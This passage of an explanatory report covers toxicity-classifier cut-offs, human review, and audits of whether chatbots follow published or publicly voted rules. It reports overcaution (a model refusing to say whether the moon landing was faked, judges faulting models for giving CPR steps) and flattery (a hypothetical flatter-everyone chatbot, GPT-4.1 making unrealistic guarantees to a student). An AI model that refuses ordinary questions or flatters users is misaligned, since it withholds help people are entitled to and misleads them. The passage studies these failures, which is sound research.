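Expected loss is lowest when we do nothing for *p* below about 0.05, add a warning between 0.05 and 0.31, and remove the comment above 0.31. This rule has two cut-offs instead of one, but putting a comment just on the wrong side of either causes a smaller loss.

Graded ranking avoids a visible line by showing a comment to fewer people as its score rises, so comments scoring 0.19 and 0.21 get almost the same treatment. But if hiding a comment from twice as many people does twice as much good or harm, the cost rule still favours showing it to everyone or to no one. The rule favours partial demotion only if the effects are not proportional in this way, for instance if losing the last few readers hurts an author more than losing the first few. Partial demotion is also harder to challenge, because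 authors may never find out that it happened.

### Human review near the line

People can check the cases where the classifier is least useful. Suppose a review costs 0.4 on the same scale and always finds the right answer. Leaving a comment up costs less than a review if *p* is below 0.1, and removing it costs less if *p* is above 0.6, so the platform should send everything between 0.1 and 0.6 to a reviewer. Most of this range is above the cut-off of 0.2 because a miss costs more than a wrongful removal. If a review costs 0.8 or more, no comment is worth reviewing.

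This works when the classifier is unsure about something a reviewer can find out, such as whether two users are friends joking with each other. It does not work when a score of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of people find the comment toxic. A single reviewer would then only add one more opinion, and the decision would depend on who was on duty. A panel would be fairer, but its votes would need a cut-off as well. Meta offers something close to a panel for its notes. Someone whose post has a note can request another review by different contributors, and if they agree that the note is not helpful, Meta takes it down.

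### Different cut-offs for different communities

Two forums could use the same classifier with different cut-offs that reflect their own value judgments, and neither would need to train a model. A support group for survivors of abuse might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and remove every post that scores above 0.1. A debating club might consider a false alarm three times as bad as a miss and remove only posts that score above 0.75.

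That is enough if the forums disagree only about how serious each kind of error is, but people also disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+. If 40 per cent of otherwise similar non-LGBTQ+ participants call a comment toxic, this ratio implies that about 52 per cent of LGBTQ+ participants would, which is enough to change a majority label.

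A lower cut-off can make up for a difference like this if one group is stricter about everything, but not if the groups rank comments differently. Suppose one forum uses a reclaimed slur affectionately but objects to a certain political joke, while the classifier scores the slur higher than the joke. Any cut-off that removes the joke also removes the slur, so the forum needs a model fitted to its own members' judgments.

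A lower cut-off also does not help a community that casts too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, close to the overall rate. Greek users would therefore gain more from additional raters than from a lower cut-off.

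## Testing the executable form against people's judgments

A group that has voted on how a chatbot should behave may want to know whether the finished chatbot reflects those votes. Researchers can test this in three ways.

- A *prediction* test compares the choices of the executable form with choices people made on cases that the developers had set aside.
- An *adherence* test checks whether the trained system follows the executable form, such as a list of rules.
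- An *acceptance* test asks people whether they approve of the result.

Doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the others. Suppose the organisers turn a vote for honest chatbots into the rule "Choose the most flattering response", and the developers train a chatbot that flatters everyone. This chatbot would do very well on adherence but badly on prediction. Some users might accept it because they enjoy the flattery.

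### The highest possible agreement

The usual measure in a prediction test is reconstruction accuracy. The best possible score is often well below 100 per cent, because people disagree. Suppose many people compare three pairs of replies, and the majorities are 51, 70 and 95 per cent. A reward model has to pick one reply in each pair. If it always picks the majority's choice, it matches

(51 + 70 + 95)/3 = 72 per cent

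of people's choices on average, and any other set of picks would match fewer.

A score of 68 per cent would therefore be good for this group but poor for a group whose majorities averaged 95 per cent. One way to allow for this is to express the score's gain over guessing as a share of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. Here that is (68 − 50)/(72 − 50), or 82 per cent.

Raw agreement also gives higher scores to forms that ignore minorities. Suppose a chatbot gives each reply as often as people prefer it, so a reply preferred by 51 per cent of people appears 51 per cent of the time. On the first pair, its chance of matching a random person's choice is 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50 per cent. On the other two pairs the figures are 58 and 90.5 per cent, for an average of 66 per cent. This chatbot reproduces the group's divisions exactly but scores six points lower than one that always sides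 with the majority. A developer who wants to preserve the divisions should compare predicted shares with actual shares for each pair.

Developers need several people to judge the same pair to estimate the ceiling, though two per pair are enough for a rough range. In the example, two random people agree 66 per cent of the time. Always siding with the majority matches people at least as often as copying a random person does, so the ceiling is at least 66 per cent. If *a* is the average rate of agreement between two people, the ceiling is also at most (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2, which is 78 per cent here. With only one judgment per pair, developers cannot tell whether a low match rate comes from disagreement among people or from a form that predicts badly.

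*C3AI* had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, choose between two replies in 1,800 conversations, following one of 185 principles at a time. Its choices matched people's 57.8 per cent of the time on average, and even the best principle reached only 62.5 per cent. This low agreement could mean that the people were divided, that the model applied the principles badly, or that one principle is too little to explain a choice, and the average does not show which. OpenAI's figure of 80 per cent agreement with its Model Spec is likewise hard to judge without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another.

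### Results for the public-constitution model

Huang and colleagues wanted the model's behaviour to be consistent with the public's preferences. They had no direct measure of this, or of whether the model followed its 75 rules, so they used existing tests to compare it with the model trained on Anthropic's constitution.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
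| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

The first two rows show only that the public's rules did not damage the model's abilities. For the other two rows, paid American raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. An Elo gap of 22 means the higher-scoring model should win about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers call the gap "only just statistically significant", although their abstract describes the two models as equivalent on these evaluations. Their table labels the row "harmfulness", while the text treats a higher score as better, but the gap is small whichever is right. The raters were not the people who voted on the rules, so their choices do not show whether the voters would think the model reflected their wishes.

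The models differed most clearly on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions cannot be answered from the information given, and the benchmark tests whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The public-constitution model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status.

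Because the two models otherwise had the same training, this is reasonable evidence that the public's rules changed the model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the change was faithful to the vote, because a developer could have written a strict constitution against stereotypes without asking anyone and might have got the same scores. BBQ also covers only a few of the 75 rules and does not measure whether the model became more creative or less jealous of humans. The result for disability comes closest to testing fidelity, but the public's rule on disability is about accessibility rather than stereotypes.

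A bias benchmark can also miss bias. Bell and colleagues found almost identical BBQ scores for the models trained on their two constitutions. But when they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they judged 6 per cent of the Inverse model's replies discriminatory and none of the Grounded model's.

Another of Huang and colleagues' tests, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of American political groups. The public-constitution model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's rules on impartiality. A low score may therefore be what the voters wanted, since someone with firm views on gun control can still want a chatbot not to take a side.

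The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When they quoted the public rule against giving information without high confidence in it, the public-constitution model agreed with the rule, while the other model replied that it did not have principles in that sense. Agreeing with the rule doesn't show that the model follows it, though. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model explained why scientists consider it real, and the other model refused to answer. This explanation is also hard to score for adherence, because it fits the public's rules on objectivity, but a strict judge could argue that it breaks the rule favouring information that reflects "all sides of a situation".

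### Which rules a trained model follows

A more direct test of adherence checks each rule separately. *C3AI* used the 58 principles of Anthropic's older constitution to train a small model based on Llama-3-8B. It then gave the trained model and its starting model 300 prompts from a harmlessness dataset. For each principle, a judge model chose which of the two replies followed it better.

| Principle (the researchers' label) | Trained model's win rate |
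|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | 62.7% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | 62.0% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% |
| Friendly Response | 25.7% |
| Humanity First | 24.7% |
| Ethical Sensitivity | 23.3% |

The model lost to its starting model more often than it won, averaged over the principles it had been trained on. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates are prohibitions, while eight of the ten with the lowest describe what the model should do. The researchers suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals such as benefiting humanity.

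The prompts may also explain part of this pattern. A cautious reply to a harmful request is less aggressive but often less friendly, so training could improve one score while worsening the other. The win rates also measure change rather than adherence, so a model that starts out very friendly can lose most comparisons on friendliness and still be friendly. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the principle with the lowest win rate is itself worded as something to avoid.

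In the earlier prediction test, by contrast, positively worded principles had 27 per cent higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones, which would raise a match rate of 55 per cent to about 61 per cent. A developer who selects rules by how well they predict people's choices may therefore pick ones that the model has trouble learning.

The researchers trained another model on only 15 of the 58 principles, and its average win rate was 45.9 per cent, almost the same as with all 58. If this also holds for larger models, someone testing a finished chatbot might not notice that the developers had left out three quarters of a public constitution.

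Poor adherence can also result from the training method. *Reflect* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini in two ways, using data generated from a constitution of 12 rules, and then rated the replies it gave without the rules in its prompt. Training it to imitate good replies raised its average rating from 1.68 to 4.60, while direct preference optimisation raised it only to 1.70.

### Audits of published rules

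Researchers outside a company can test its commercial models against its published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose that, at a minimum, a company's model should follow the company's rules as judged by another copy of that model. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts and kept 20 for each rule. One prompt, written as if by a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement, tested OpenAI's rule about being "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees.

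Anthropic's models followed their rules in 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. For Google, the researchers used a 2022 list of rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, which Google's later models were not necessarily meant to follow. They also chose prompts to produce both good and bad replies, so these figures do not measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary use.

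OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm required the assistant to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When a situation called for CPR, several models explained how to perform it, and the judges marked them all as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the letter of the rule over its spirit. People who want a chatbot to prevent imminent harm would presumably want those instructions, so a higher adherence score here would mean that the model reflected their wishes less accurately.

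Small tests can also miss rare failures. A model that breaks a rule in 5 per cent of relevant cases has a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20 prompts for that rule. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports serious violations separately because a good average win rate can hide them. Its training method reduced violations relative to a baseline in all five models tested, even on rules not used in training.

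### Testing rules that conflict

A model may also break a rule because another rule requires it to. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and having language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

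Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The spread of these scores measured how much the models disagreed. Three judge models then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec.

All five models failed the check in 9.7 per cent of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of the cases where they disagreed least. If five very different replies all break the rules, there may be no reply that follows all the rules. In one case, answering a possibly dangerous question broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions. An ordinary adherence test would count this as five failures by the models, although the fault was in the document.

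The 9.7 per cent failure rate includes only replies that most of the judges objected to. If one objection is enough, the rate rises to 49.4 per cent. The judges agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time, and many of their disagreements were about what a rule meant. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge found no false statements in it, but another thought that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy.

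Researchers could test a public constitution in the same way. He and colleagues found that one of the public's statements in Collective Constitutional AI asks for a chatbot that is "always intensely honest" and another asks for one that always takes people's feelings into account. The two conflict when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. Members of the public could judge replies to that request, which would show what they want when they cannot have both.

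More recent audits test more than single replies. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tests models against them in long conversations where the other side tries to make the model break them. Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced OpenAI's own set of tests in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should regularly report how well their models follow their published rules. Such reports would help a group that had voted on the rules if the reports gave separate results for each rule.

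### Asking people whether they accept the result

Few projects have asked people to approve the finished rules, and fewer have asked the people whose judgments the rules came from. Konya and colleagues held a second vote on their objectives, but with new participants and before the experts wrote the rules. The people who compared Bell and colleagues' two constitutions had not contributed to either. In the food donation project, people did inspect and choose their own models, but there were only 15 participants.

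The clearest case of public approval before training is Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Its developers wanted it to follow the 11 articles of the Swiss AI Charter. Survey respondents read the full text of each article and rated how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "definitely not" (*Apertus*, 2025). Average approval was 97.3 per cent, and the lowest was 92.6 per cent, for the article on respecting the limits of professional competence.

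These percentages leave out neutral and unsure answers. With those included, approval is still very high, averaging 90.8 per cent, with a low of 86 per cent for the article on long-term thinking and sustainability. But the respondents saw the articles one at a time, with no rival versions. Bell and colleagues' participants also gave high marks to single rules from a list that most people rejected as a whole.

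Respondents also ranked the articles by importance, putting the one on knowledge and reasoning first and the one on resolving conflicts between values among the lowest. In training, a judge model scored each reply from 1 to 9 against the whole charter. The public had approved the charter's text, but not how the judge model would apply it. The model's instructions did not include the ranking, so the weight given to each article depended on the model.

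To test whether voters accept a trained model, organisers could show them replies from it and from a comparison model, without saying which is which. They should ask whether each reply is acceptable as well as which is better, because people can prefer one of two replies and dislike both. Acceptance can also be higher than the ceiling on agreement. In the original sugar tax example, all 100 people might accept the hedged reply, although only 49 rank it first.

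To handle rules that a substantial minority rejects, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. The same body would draft all the versions, so that the minority's text was no worse written than the majority's. To qualify, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, concern values instead of facts, and belong to an identifiable group, which would exclude people who share an objection but have nothing else in common.

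The researchers tested their procedure only with simulated citizens. The constitution remained stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. This is some evidence that the procedure resists sabotage, but simulations cannot show whether a real minority would be satisfied with having its version on record.

Beltoft and colleagues also want organisers to state in advance how much power participants have, from being consulted to having control. An approval vote is a much stronger safeguard if a "no" obliges the developer to change the rule or retrain the model. OpenAI's participants had no such power over the Model Spec.
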